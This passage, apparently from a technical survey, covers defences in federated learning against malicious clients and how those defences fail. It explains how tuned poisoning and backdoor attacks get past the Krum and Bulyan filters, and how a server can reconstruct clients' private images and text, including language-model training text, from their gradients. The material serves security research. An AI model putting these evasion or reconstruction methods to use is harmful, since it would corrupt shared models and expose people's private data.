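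Bulyan's check on each coordinate stops a single enormous change but not this one. With 51 workers and f = 12, Bulyan selects 27 updates. If all 12 malicious updates are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%. They set the median of a coordinate whenever at least two of the 15 honest values lie further out than theirs on the same side. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, that happens on about 70% of coordinates.

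Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers and evenly distributed data. A fifth of the workers were malicious and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Accuracy left (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Bulyan's second stage alone | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
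| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The losses must be percentages of 59.6%, not percentage points, since a model can't lose 66 points from there. In a separate run where all the workers shifted their weights by one standard deviation, the model reached 20.9%. That is almost the same as Krum's result, so Krum was probably choosing a malicious update nearly every round. Even with 5% of workers malicious, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy. Bulyan did worse than its second stage alone, which is more evidence that running Krum first doesn't help.

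Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift, but it is useless against cruder attacks. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could use one worker for a crude attack, in case the server averages, and the rest for the subtle one.

The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 malicious workers and an even smaller shift, the attackers trained the CIFAR-10 model to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner. The backdoor worked on 95.1% of marked images under Krum and 84.3% under Bulyan, but on only 7.3% under averaging. Accuracy on normal images fell to about 52% under both rules, and an operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect might not notice the drop.

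As with the one-coordinate attack on Krum, the attackers can estimate what they need from their own data if everyone's data comes from the same source.

### Small steps backwards

Krum's guarantee limits how far its output can be from the honest average, but training also needs the output to point in roughly the right direction. Late in training, staying within that limit no longer ensures the right direction, because the true gradient is close to zero while the noise in the honest updates remains. A small vector pointing the wrong way can then lie well within the spread of those updates.

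*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives an example with one weight. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217. Three attackers each send −0.1. With f = 3, Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. An attacker's nearest neighbours are the other two attackers and the honest workers that sent 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the worker that sent 0. Krum therefore outputs −0.1, which moves the model in the opposite direction to the honest average.

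Multi-Krum has the same problem here. If it keeps the six best updates, it averages the three attackers with 0, 0.02 and 0.14 and outputs −0.023. Plain averaging of all nine gives 0.111, which at least has the right sign.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 of them malicious, the most that Krum allows. They let training make some progress before the attack began, and repeated each experiment ten times. Krum failed when the attackers reversed the honest average and sent it at a tenth, half or all of its original size, but it withstood a reversed vector ten times as long. Blanchard and colleagues didn't see the problem because they had tested Krum against a large reversed vector.

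Xie and colleagues acknowledge that Krum's proof remains correct. Their attack works near convergence, where the proof's noise condition fails. They didn't test Bulyan, and say only that it "potentially shares the same flaws".

### Attacks fitted to the rule

Zhang and colleagues describe several later attacks that search for the most harmful update a rule will still accept. Fang and colleagues' attack pushes the model against its current direction of change and adjusts the size of the push until Krum selects the malicious update. An attacker can use MinMax without knowing the rule. It looks for the largest push that keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. MinSum sets a similar limit on the sum of squared distances to the honest updates.

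In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues also adapted the direction of the poisoned update. Their attackers train the current model to make more errors, then scale the resulting update to get past the server's rule.

These attacks suggest that older test results were optimistic, since a rule that resists a fixed attack may fail once the attacker tunes the attack. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) therefore built this tuning into *ByzFL*, an open-source test library. For the small-shift and reversed-gradient attacks, the library tries a range of strengths on each set of updates and keeps the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average. Its listed rules include Multi-Krum but not Bulyan. It scores each rule by its worst result across all the attacks, which is fairer than using an average because an attacker can choose the attack.

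On current evidence, Multi-Krum works well against crude attacks and badly against informed ones. In the 2026 tests by Tijani and colleagues, it withstood simple backdoors and switched labels in every set-up. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it was less accurate on digits than plain averaging against the eight attacks that manipulate updates directly. The most effective of these were the small shift, the reversed gradient and MinSum. The benchmark covered only image classifiers, a small network on digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10, so its results may not carry over to language models.

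### Honest clients with rare data

Suppose nine honest clients train a model with one weight. Five have data that pushes it up by 1, and four have data that pushes it down by 1. The average update is 0.11. With f = 2, Krum outputs 1 in every round, because clients in the larger group have more close neighbours. Multi-Krum, keeping seven updates, outputs 0.43. Both rules therefore favour the majority more than averaging does, even with no malicious clients.

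Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that Krum fails on uneven data because it is designed to select a client that represents the rest, and no such client exists. Larger batches reduce random noise, but they don't make a children's hospital's gradient resemble a cancer clinic's.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits held by 20 clients, none of them attackers. Each digit was rarer in the data than the one before. When the data was spread evenly across clients, Krum reached 97.95% accuracy, compared with 98.79% for averaging. When it was split unevenly, averaging still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90% and the median of each coordinate to 80.36%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy below 90% here means that the model learned only the two or three most common digits. The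 test images must have been unbalanced too, since a model that recognizes only three digits would otherwise score about 30%.

This is a fairness problem as well as an accuracy problem. An operator who looks only at overall accuracy sees a model that is right nine times out of ten, while clients whose data consists of rare digits get a model that never learned to recognize those digits. The worst-affected clients are often those that had the most to gain from joining, such as a hospital that treats an unusual disease and has few patients of its own.

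Rules that keep more updates lose less accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, uneven data and no attack. Averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. These overall figures don't show whether Multi-Krum's small loss was spread across all clients or fell on a few unusual ones.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness without sending abnormal updates. In the mimic attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, which gives that client too much influence. A server could notice the identical updates but couldn't tell which was the original. With five attackers among 25 clients, Krum's accuracy was 90.36% on even data and 37.33% on uneven data. Averaging reached 92.73% on the uneven data, because five extra copies of one client's update shift an average only slightly.

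### The limit that uneven data imposes

Some of this damage is unavoidable. In the earlier example, eight clients send 0 and two send 1, and the right answer is either 0 or 0.25, depending on who is malicious. If the clients disagree because their data differs, the server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so any value it settles on is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them, however long training continues.

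Let δ be the malicious share of the clients, and ζ² the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm, there are cases in which the squared length of the true gradient is still at least a constant times δζ² at the end of training, whereas it would be zero at the optimum. This lower bound is zero only if there are no attackers or all honest clients have the same expected gradient.

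Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, connect this limit to the robustness coefficient κ, which measures how far a rule's output can be from the honest average. For clients that compute gradients on all their data, they prove that after T rounds

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \leq 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the honest clients' average error, $\theta_0$ the starting model, $\hat\theta$ the final one, $\mathcal{L}^*$ the lowest possible error and L a measure of how quickly gradients change. G² is an upper limit on the same spread as ζ². The last term vanishes with more rounds, but 4κG² stays.

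For ten clients with f = 2, Multi-Krum's κ is at most 4.4, so training could stop improving while the true gradient's length is still about four times the typical distance between a client's gradient and the average. With the best possible κ, 1/3, that ratio would be about 1.2.

One way round the limit is to use a model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero together, and a malicious update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to the optimum in this case and consider it realistic for modern networks. But their proof requires the honest gradients to be similar. With a fifth of the clients malicious and the constant in their robustness definition equal to 1, the honest gradients may typically differ from their average by no more than 29% of its length. Clients who disagree about the right answer, such as users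 who complete the same sentence differently, can't all have zero gradients however large the model is.

### Averaging over past rounds

The small-shift attack hides in the random noise of honest updates, so one remedy is momentum, the running average described earlier:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the new gradient and β is a number below 1, often 0.9 or 0.99. With β = 0.99, the random part of an honest update shrinks by a factor of about 14, so an attacker who wants to stay within the honest spread must shrink its shift by a similar factor.

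Farhadkhani and colleagues, whose proof for momentum covers evenly distributed data, also ran about 1,500 experiments. They credit El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with first noticing that momentum helps. In the main comparison, five of 15 clients were malicious on the digits and five of 25 on CIFAR-10. The attackers used the small shift, the reversed gradient, flipped signs or flipped labels. With β = 0.99, the rules that met the paper's robustness criterion, including its variant of Krum, came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Without momentum (β = 0), the attackers could seriously damage training, especially with the small shift. Momentum didn't protect a weaker rule that failed the criterion.

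But too much momentum makes the running average drift away from the current true gradient, because the average includes gradients computed for earlier versions of the model. The proof requires a β that balances the two effects.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) combines momentum with centred clipping. The server starts from a guess at the honest average, such as its previous result, and limits how far any client can pull the new result away from it. The server discards no client, so unusual honest clients keep some influence. In the digit test with the mimic attack and uneven data, this rule reached 91.53%, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for federated learning. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the operator must know how noisy the gradients are to set the limit, and that the guarantee holds only when at most about one client in ten is an attacker.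 In their experiments, momentum of 0.99 helped clipping against the small shift but badly hurt it against flipped labels.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to the clients' momenta for Muon, a newer training method. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) combines two layers of momentum with compressed messages.

Momentum can't remove the differences between clients' data. If a hospital's patients differ from those at other hospitals, its gradients also differ in every round, and averaging over rounds only makes that difference clearer.

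### Mixing updates before filtering them

The server can make uneven honest updates more alike by averaging some of them together before it applies a rule such as Krum. In bucketing, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into buckets of s, and applies the rule to the bucket averages. With s = 2, the expected squared distance between honest inputs halves. But one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so the malicious share of inputs can double. In the test with 25 clients and five attackers, the server gets 13 buckets, of which up to five may be bad, the most that Krum tolerates among 13 inputs.

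Bucketing improved Krum's accuracy in the digit tests. Without attackers, it rose from 89.90% to 93.27% on unbalanced, uneven data, and under the mimic attack it rose from 37.33% to 53.15%. Averaging still did better in both cases.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, instead of averaging random groups. The server then applies the rule to these averages. Each average reflects most of the clients, and far-off malicious updates mostly drop out. The extra work grows as n²d, like Krum's.

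Allouah and colleagues tested both methods on handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and extremely uneven data. All the clients used momentum. Each rule faced five attacks: flipped signs, flipped labels, mimicry, the small shift and the reversed gradient, the last two with tuned strength. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the five. Without attackers, averaging reached 98%.

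| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median of each coordinate | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed average of each coordinate | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Krum alone did no better than guessing, even with momentum of 0.9. Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case accuracy, but even the best combination lost about 19 points. Bucketing made the geometric median worse, probably because the spoiled buckets mattered more than the reduced spread. The test didn't include Multi-Krum or Bulyan. It recorded the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which makes every method look better than it would in practice, since an operator may not know when to stop.

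Mixing improves the theoretical guarantee mainly when attackers are a small fraction of clients. If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For ten clients with f = 2, this bound is 2(κ + 1), which is worse than κ, so the lemma does not guarantee an improvement. For 100 clients with f = 2, mixing lowers Multi-Krum's bound from about 1.5 to 0.4.

### How many attackers are realistic?

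Most of these experiments assume that a tenth to a half of the participants are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that this is absurd for phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million devices. They estimate a realistic share of at most 0.01% for attackers who manipulate updates, which requires breaking into the phone's software, and 0.1% for attackers who only poison data. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each, before the cost of breaking into them and avoiding detection.

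The simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 selected per round. At realistic shares of attackers, the best attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under Multi-Krum, a trimmed average of each coordinate, and norm-bounding. Norm-bounding shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length, then averages all the updates. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most accuracy losses stayed below one point.

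They therefore question whether a more complicated rule is worth the extra computation. With 5,000 phones per round, Multi-Krum would compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm-bounding processes each update once.

Shejwalkar and colleagues make a strong case for norm-bounding, but their claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" depends on the set-up. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round uses 50 clients, an attacker is selected about once in 200 rounds. With 5,000 clients per round, at least one is selected in about 39% of rounds. They note that under plain averaging, a single selected attacker who manipulates its update stops the model from learning any further.

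They also measure an attacked model by its highest accuracy in any round, so progress made before the first attack still counts. Even so, accuracy with averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 when 0.01% of clients were malicious. For handwritten characters, the paper's summary reports a loss of 10 points, but its detailed analysis reports about 2. The paper calls a loss of 3 to 7 points significant for a real product.

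The argument also covers only untargeted attacks, but a backdoor can do harm without lowering overall accuracy. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 0.01% of participants were enough to make a backdoor work half the time. Norm-bounding would probably have weakened that attack if it relied on oversized updates. The paper also assumes that the operator already keeps out sybils, because a company that can't do so should fix that before using federated learning. That is reasonable advice for Google, but a smaller operator may not have Google's means of verifying devices.

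In a federation of organisations, one compromised member can be a large share of the total, such as 10% among ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control a hospital or bank for long, because these organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They also found that poisoned data alone had no effect in this setting, even under averaging. But contracts don't prevent hardware failures or software bugs. A faulty hospital wouldn't tune its update to get past Krum, so a federation that worries mainly about faults needs much less protection than the experiments with informed attackers suggest.

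## What can a server learn from one participant's raw update?

Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FoolsGold require the server to read every client's update in every round, even when nobody is attacking. A client computes its update from the shared model, the training program and its private data. The server already knows the model and the program, so it can try to infer the private data from the update.

The update is large enough to hold that information. A 224 × 224 colour photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers, while an update for the digit network mentioned earlier contains 1.66 million.

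### Dividing one gradient by another

In some networks, working backwards takes a single division. In a fully connected layer, each neuron j multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias: $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. Let $c_j$ be the rate at which the model's error $L$ changes with $z_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = c_j\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = c_j.$$

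The server doesn't know $c_j$, but dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels it and leaves the input x. Suppose the input is an image of three pixels, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and $c_j$ is −0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and a bias gradient of −0.4, and the division returns the three pixels exactly. The division also works if the client sends its change in weights after one training step, because the step size cancels too.

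The label is just as easy to recover. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, for which the gradient of class k's bias in the last layer is the probability the model assigns to k, minus 1 if k is the correct label. With one example, only the correct class has a negative gradient. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses similar reasoning to show that the label can always be recovered from the gradient in such models.

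With two examples in the batch, the division returns a mixture of them. Adding a second image, (0.6, 0.1, 0.5), with $c_j$ = 0.1 gives (0.07, 1.17, 0.5), which matches neither image and includes an impossible pixel value. But many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero and pass back no gradient when $z_j$ is negative. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's gradients still recovers the image exactly.

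*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this to larger batches. The server recovers an image that is alone on some neuron, tries each possible label to find the right one, computes what that image contributed to the whole gradient, and subtracts it. Neurons that only this image and one other had activated now have a single image left, so the server can repeat the process. Before each subtraction, it checks that the candidate image would have produced the observed gradients, so that it doesn't subtract a mixture of images by mistake.

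The test used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The table shows the share of a batch that a server recovered from one gradient without altering the model.

| Data | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 small images | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| Phone motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
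| MNIST digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The network's weights were random starting values, although the abstract describes it as "honestly trained". The tests also used 64-bit arithmetic, which probably helps an attack that relies on repeated subtraction. The figures therefore apply better to the first round of training a simple network than to the middle of a long run.

The server recovers unusual images first, because they activate neurons that few other images do. In one batch of 256, the process stopped after recovering 61 images, mostly atypical, such as unusually dark photographs. If the same holds for medical records, the patients whose records least resemble the others are most at risk. The filtering rules also treat clients with unusual data worst.

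### Guessing the data until the gradients match

Most image networks begin with a convolution, which applies the same weights to every patch of the image, so the division returns a blend of patches. The server can instead search for data that would have produced the update:

1. It starts with a random image.
2. It computes the gradient that the shared model would give for that image.
3. It measures how far this gradient is from the client's.
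4. It adjusts the image to reduce the difference, and repeats from step 2, often thousands of times.

In symbols, the server looks for the image x that minimises

$$D\big(\nabla L(x,y),\, g\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x),$$

where g is the client's gradient, y the label, D a measure of distance, and ω a penalty on images that look unnatural, with strength λ.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this attack, now called gradient inversion, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token. The target in their public code was a small, old-fashioned network. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues compared only the directions of the two gradients and added a penalty that favours smooth images. They reconstructed high-resolution images from trained deep networks and concluded that averaging over several images or training steps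 doesn't protect users.

Later work was more cautious. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) noted that the attacks had worked only on batches of up to 100 images. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) found the published attacks impractical when clients update their batch-normalisation statistics, the running averages that many image networks use to rescale their internal values. But it also presented an attack that works in that case.

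Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that Geiping and colleagues' attack did worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and trained models. A single image in a 50-layer network was harder to reconstruct than a batch of 64 in an 18-layer one. Images were also harder to reconstruct when others in the batch had the same label. In batches of four small images, the structural similarity between the reconstructions and the originals (1 means identical) was 0.74 when all the labels differed and 0.41 when all four were the same.

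Guo and colleagues also let clients train for several steps before reporting, as FedAvg does. The similarity never exceeded 0.53 when the server knew the client's batch size, step size and number of epochs (passes over its data), and never exceeded 0.23 when the server ignored the local training. They conclude that FedAvg itself resists the attack. The low scores support this, but extra epochs added no protection when the server knew the settings. With batches of 16, the similarity was 0.51 after one epoch and 0.53 after five.

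Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, make the strongest case that modern image models are safe from a server that only reads updates. They attacked five modern networks trained on ImageNet, in conditions that favoured the attacker: one image per batch, a single training step and a known label. Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the usual way. But small design choices matter, since an 18-layer network leaked images from a batch of 16 when normalisation came before each convolution, though not when it came after.

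Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software and so has an interest in the result. The team acknowledges that each setting used one target image and that the attacker had no generative model trained on similar data. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

An attacker with a generative model can produce much sharper pictures, but these aren't always evidence of a leak. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise in one such attack, the attack still produced plausible images of the right class. It needed only the label and a generator that could already produce such images.

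Valadi and colleagues leave out attacks based on exact algebra on the grounds that these typically require the server to modify the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that the server doesn't need to do so when the first layer is fully connected. The two studies are compatible because an operator's risk depends heavily on which kind of network it trains.

### Text is easier to recover

Language models are more exposed than image models because text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a known list. The model represents each token as a vector of d numbers. In the attention layers, every column of one block of the gradient is a combination of the vectors for the client's tokens. If the batch contains fewer than d tokens, these combinations fill only part of the d-dimensional space. The server can then check every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors lie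 in that part, since the vector for a token the client didn't use is very unlikely to lie there. An earlier attack, DAGER, works this way.

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) search, one token at a time, for vectors that fit the same space in 15 layers at once. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion weights, using passages of 16 tokens. The attack scored 98.8 for one passage and 92.2 for eight, where 100 means that the recovered tokens match the originals completely. The server had to know the number of passages and their lengths. The method stops working as the number of tokens in a batch approaches d, because the combinations then fill the whole space.

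*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacks longer texts, film reviews of up to 512 tokens. It assembles many candidate reviews and selects the few whose gradients add up to the observed gradient. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the overlap with the original reviews was 89 out of 100 for a batch of four and 76 for a batch of 16, compared with 58 and 32 for DAGER. On the much smaller GPT-2, an attack on 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

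Local training gave little protection against this attack. When clients fine-tuned GPT-2 on short film reviews for ten epochs before sending their updates, the overlap was still about 95, and it was no lower after 20 epochs. The step sizes were small, so the weights probably moved too little to blur the gradients. The attack worked slightly better in tests with even smaller steps.

### Was this record used, and what are the client's data like?

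Membership inference tests whether a client trained on a record the attacker already has. The server can do this by computing the gradient for that record and checking whether the client's update points slightly in the same direction. If the client is a cancer clinic, a positive result effectively reveals the person's diagnosis.

Suppose the update is the average of 100 records' gradients, all equally long and at right angles to one another. Its cosine similarity to each of those gradients is 1/√100 = 0.1. In a model with 1.66 million weights, its similarity to an unrelated record's gradient would typically be about 0.001. Even with 10,000 records in the average, the similarity would be about ten times higher for an included record than for an unrelated one. In this idealised calculation, a batch large enough to prevent reconstruction could therefore still reveal whether a particular record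 was in it.

Real gradients aren't at right angles to one another, because similar records change the model in similar ways. An update may therefore match a record that isn't in the participant's data, so the attacker needs to know how strong a match to expect from such a record. *FedMIA*, an attack described in *United We Defend* (2026), estimates that strength from the other clients' updates, then combines the evidence from many rounds. A server running Multi-Krum or FoolsGold already has those updates.

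*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes a second clue: a record the model has already learned changes the weights very little. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) adapts membership inference to language models. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol and has no samples of the client's data.

Property inference reveals facts about a client's data as a whole, and some of these follow from the label formula above. If a model predicts whether patients will die, the bias gradient of its output is the average predicted risk minus the share of patients in the batch who died. Suppose the untrained model predicts 50% for everyone and a hospital sends a bias gradient of 0.38. The server then knows 12% of the patients in that batch died, however large the batch was. After several local steps, or once the predictions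 vary between patients, the server can only estimate the figure.

To infer properties unrelated to the label, such as whether a clinic treats mostly elderly patients, an attacker can train a classifier on updates computed from its own data with and without the property. FoolsGold already allows a cruder inference. When it finds that two honest clients' updates keep pointing in the same direction, the server learns that their data are probably alike.

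### A server that alters the model

A server that changes the model it sends out can recover far more than one that follows the protocol and only reads what it receives. In *Robbing the Fed*, an attack that Guo and colleagues tested, the server inserts a fully connected layer at the start of the network. Every neuron in this layer measures the same quantity, such as the image's brightness, but with a different cut-off. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of images whose brightness falls between their cut-offs. If there is only one such image, the division described earlier recovers it exactly. With 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered between 60 and 64 of 64 images at every batch size from 1 to 64.

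Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi changed only the biases in the model's first layer, so that more neurons each responded to only one image. For a batch of 300 ImageNet photographs, this raised the share recovered from 11.9% to 98.0%. A batch size that protects a client from a server that only reads its updates may therefore not protect it from one that alters the model.

Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes, and they recommend that clients check each model before training. A hospital's IT staff could do this, but a phone's owner can't, and any automatic check on the phone probably comes from the company that runs the server.

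### The risk over a whole training run

A server that only reads updates is unlikely to reconstruct a scan from a hospital that trains a modern image network on large batches with many local steps. Krum's noise condition also pushes clients towards large batches. The risk is much higher for models trained on tables or text, especially if a client has few records, because its batch can't be larger than its data set.

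In the best-known real case, two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning on tabular data to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023 Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the models they exchanged might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, though not easily. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended as a result. They tested only images, so they say the regulator's concern about tabular data remains open. A reading server completely recovered the sensor records in the table above in batches of 64, which suggests that the regulator was right to worry.

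Repetition makes things worse for participants that return. A hospital that joins every round may send thousands of updates, of which the server needs only one from a favourable batch. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that combine what leaks over several rounds. Momentum, which makes robust rules work better, doesn't hide the individual gradients either. A server that has a client's running average from two consecutive rounds can solve the formula for the new gradient:

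$$g_t = \frac{m_t - \beta\, m_{t-1}}{1-\beta}.$$

With β = 0.99, the latest gradient is 100 times the new average minus 99 times the old one. A phone that takes part once reveals only one update, but that update comes from a small batch because the phone holds few messages, and small batches are usually easier to reconstruct.

Masking the updates so that the server sees only their sum would remove most of these risks, but *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovers text even from combined updates.

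## Why can these rules not run on masked updates?

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of its clients' updates without seeing any individual update. The idea is older than federated learning. Engineers first used it to total readings from wireless sensors, and later from smart meters (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026, *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*).

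Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google adapted secure aggregation to phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016). Their example is a keyboard model that predicts the next word. For each vocabulary word, such a model usually has at least one weight whose gradient is non-zero only if the client typed that word. The server can therefore tell from a raw update which words a person recently typed, but from the sum it learns only that somebody in the group typed them.

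### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C train a model with one weight, and their updates, rounded to whole numbers, are 9, 11 and −5. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which treats numbers that differ by a multiple of 100 as equal, so 127 becomes 27 and −5 becomes 95.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask from 0 to 99 that the server doesn't know. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. For example, with three clients, A and B draw 41, A and C draw 77, and B and C draw 58. The clients then send 27, 28 and 60. These add up to 115, or 15 modulo 100, which is the sum of the true updates because the masks cancel. The server learns nothing about A's update from A's message alone, because every value from 0 to 99 is equally likely to have produced 27.

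Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks don't cancel. If C disappears before sending its message, the other two add up to 55 instead of 20, because C's masks, 77 and 58, are still in the sum. A and B could tell the server these masks, but they might disconnect too, so the clients use secret sharing beforehand. This splits a number into pieces from which it can be recovered only when enough of them are combined. C can split 77 into 82, 87 and 92, the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 of a straight line that starts at 77. Any two of these determine the line and therefore 77, while one alone fits any starting height. (Real systems do this modulo a prime number, which makes the last statement exactly true.) The server collects the pieces, rebuilds C's masks and subtracts their sum, 135, from 55, which leaves −80, or 20.

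This repair can expose the update of a client that was only slow. Suppose C's message of 60 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's masks. The server adds 135 to 60 and gets 95 modulo 100, which is C's update of −5. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second, private mask that each client draws alone and also splits into pieces.

| Client | Update | Pairwise masks | Message with these | Private mask | Message actually sent |
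|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +41, +77 | 27 | +15 | 42 |
| B | 11 | −41, +58 | 28 | +62 | 90 |
| C | −5 | −77, −58 | 60 | +33 | 93 |

For each client, the others hand over the pieces of its pairwise masks if it dropped out, or the pieces of its private mask if its message arrived, but never both. If C's 93 arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get 28, but the private mask still hides the −5.

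A dishonest server could try to collect both kinds of pieces by telling some clients that C dropped out and others that it didn't. Bonawitz and colleagues require pieces from more than half of the clients to rebuild a secret if the server follows the protocol. They raise this threshold to two thirds if the server lies about dropouts, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the original protocol's five steps as advertising keys, sharing keys, collecting masked inputs, checking consistency and unmasking.

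Real updates are long lists of fractions, so each client first rounds its numbers to integers. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this reduces accuracy very little if the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2³² or more. Two clients derive a short shared seed from each other's public keys and both expand it into the same long mask, so they don't have to exchange a million random numbers.

This keeps communication low. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers each, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Most of the increase comes from widening each number to 26 bits, so that the sum of 1,024 of them can't overflow. The server's work grows faster. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) puts its computation at the order of n²d, the same as Krum's. Later protocols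 reduce this computation by having each client share masks with only about log n others.

### The same sum, two different answers

The five updates 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1 and −10 from the earlier example add up to −6. Five updates of −1.2 also add up to −6. With f = 1 and m = 4, Multi-Krum returns 1.0 for the first group and −1.2 for the second. A server that can recover only the sum cannot distinguish the two groups, so no calculation on the sum, however much computing power it uses, can give the correct result for both.

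Similar pairs exist for the other rules. For Bulyan with seven clients and f = 1, the updates 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 and −13 have the same sum as seven updates of −1, but the rule returns 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. For FoolsGold, if two clients send (1, 0, 0) in the first round and a third sends (0, 1, 1), the first two updates point in the same direction, so the rule gives them no weight and outputs (0, 1, 1). If the three clients had sent (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sum would be the same, but no two updates would point in similar directions and FoolsGold would output (2, 1, 1).

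The server receives one masked message from each client, but comparing these messages doesn't show how similar the updates are, because the distance between two messages depends on the masks. In the table, A sends 42 and B sends 90, which are 48 apart. If B and C had drawn 13 instead of 58 as their common mask, B would have sent 45, only 3 away from A's message, although no update had changed.

For vectors with a million entries, the distances between masked messages differ only by chance, by around a tenth of a percent. Krum would therefore select a message at random and output a vector of random numbers. The similarities that FoolsGold would compute between masked messages are just as useless.

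Could each client do part of the comparison on its own update before masking? The squared distance between two updates is

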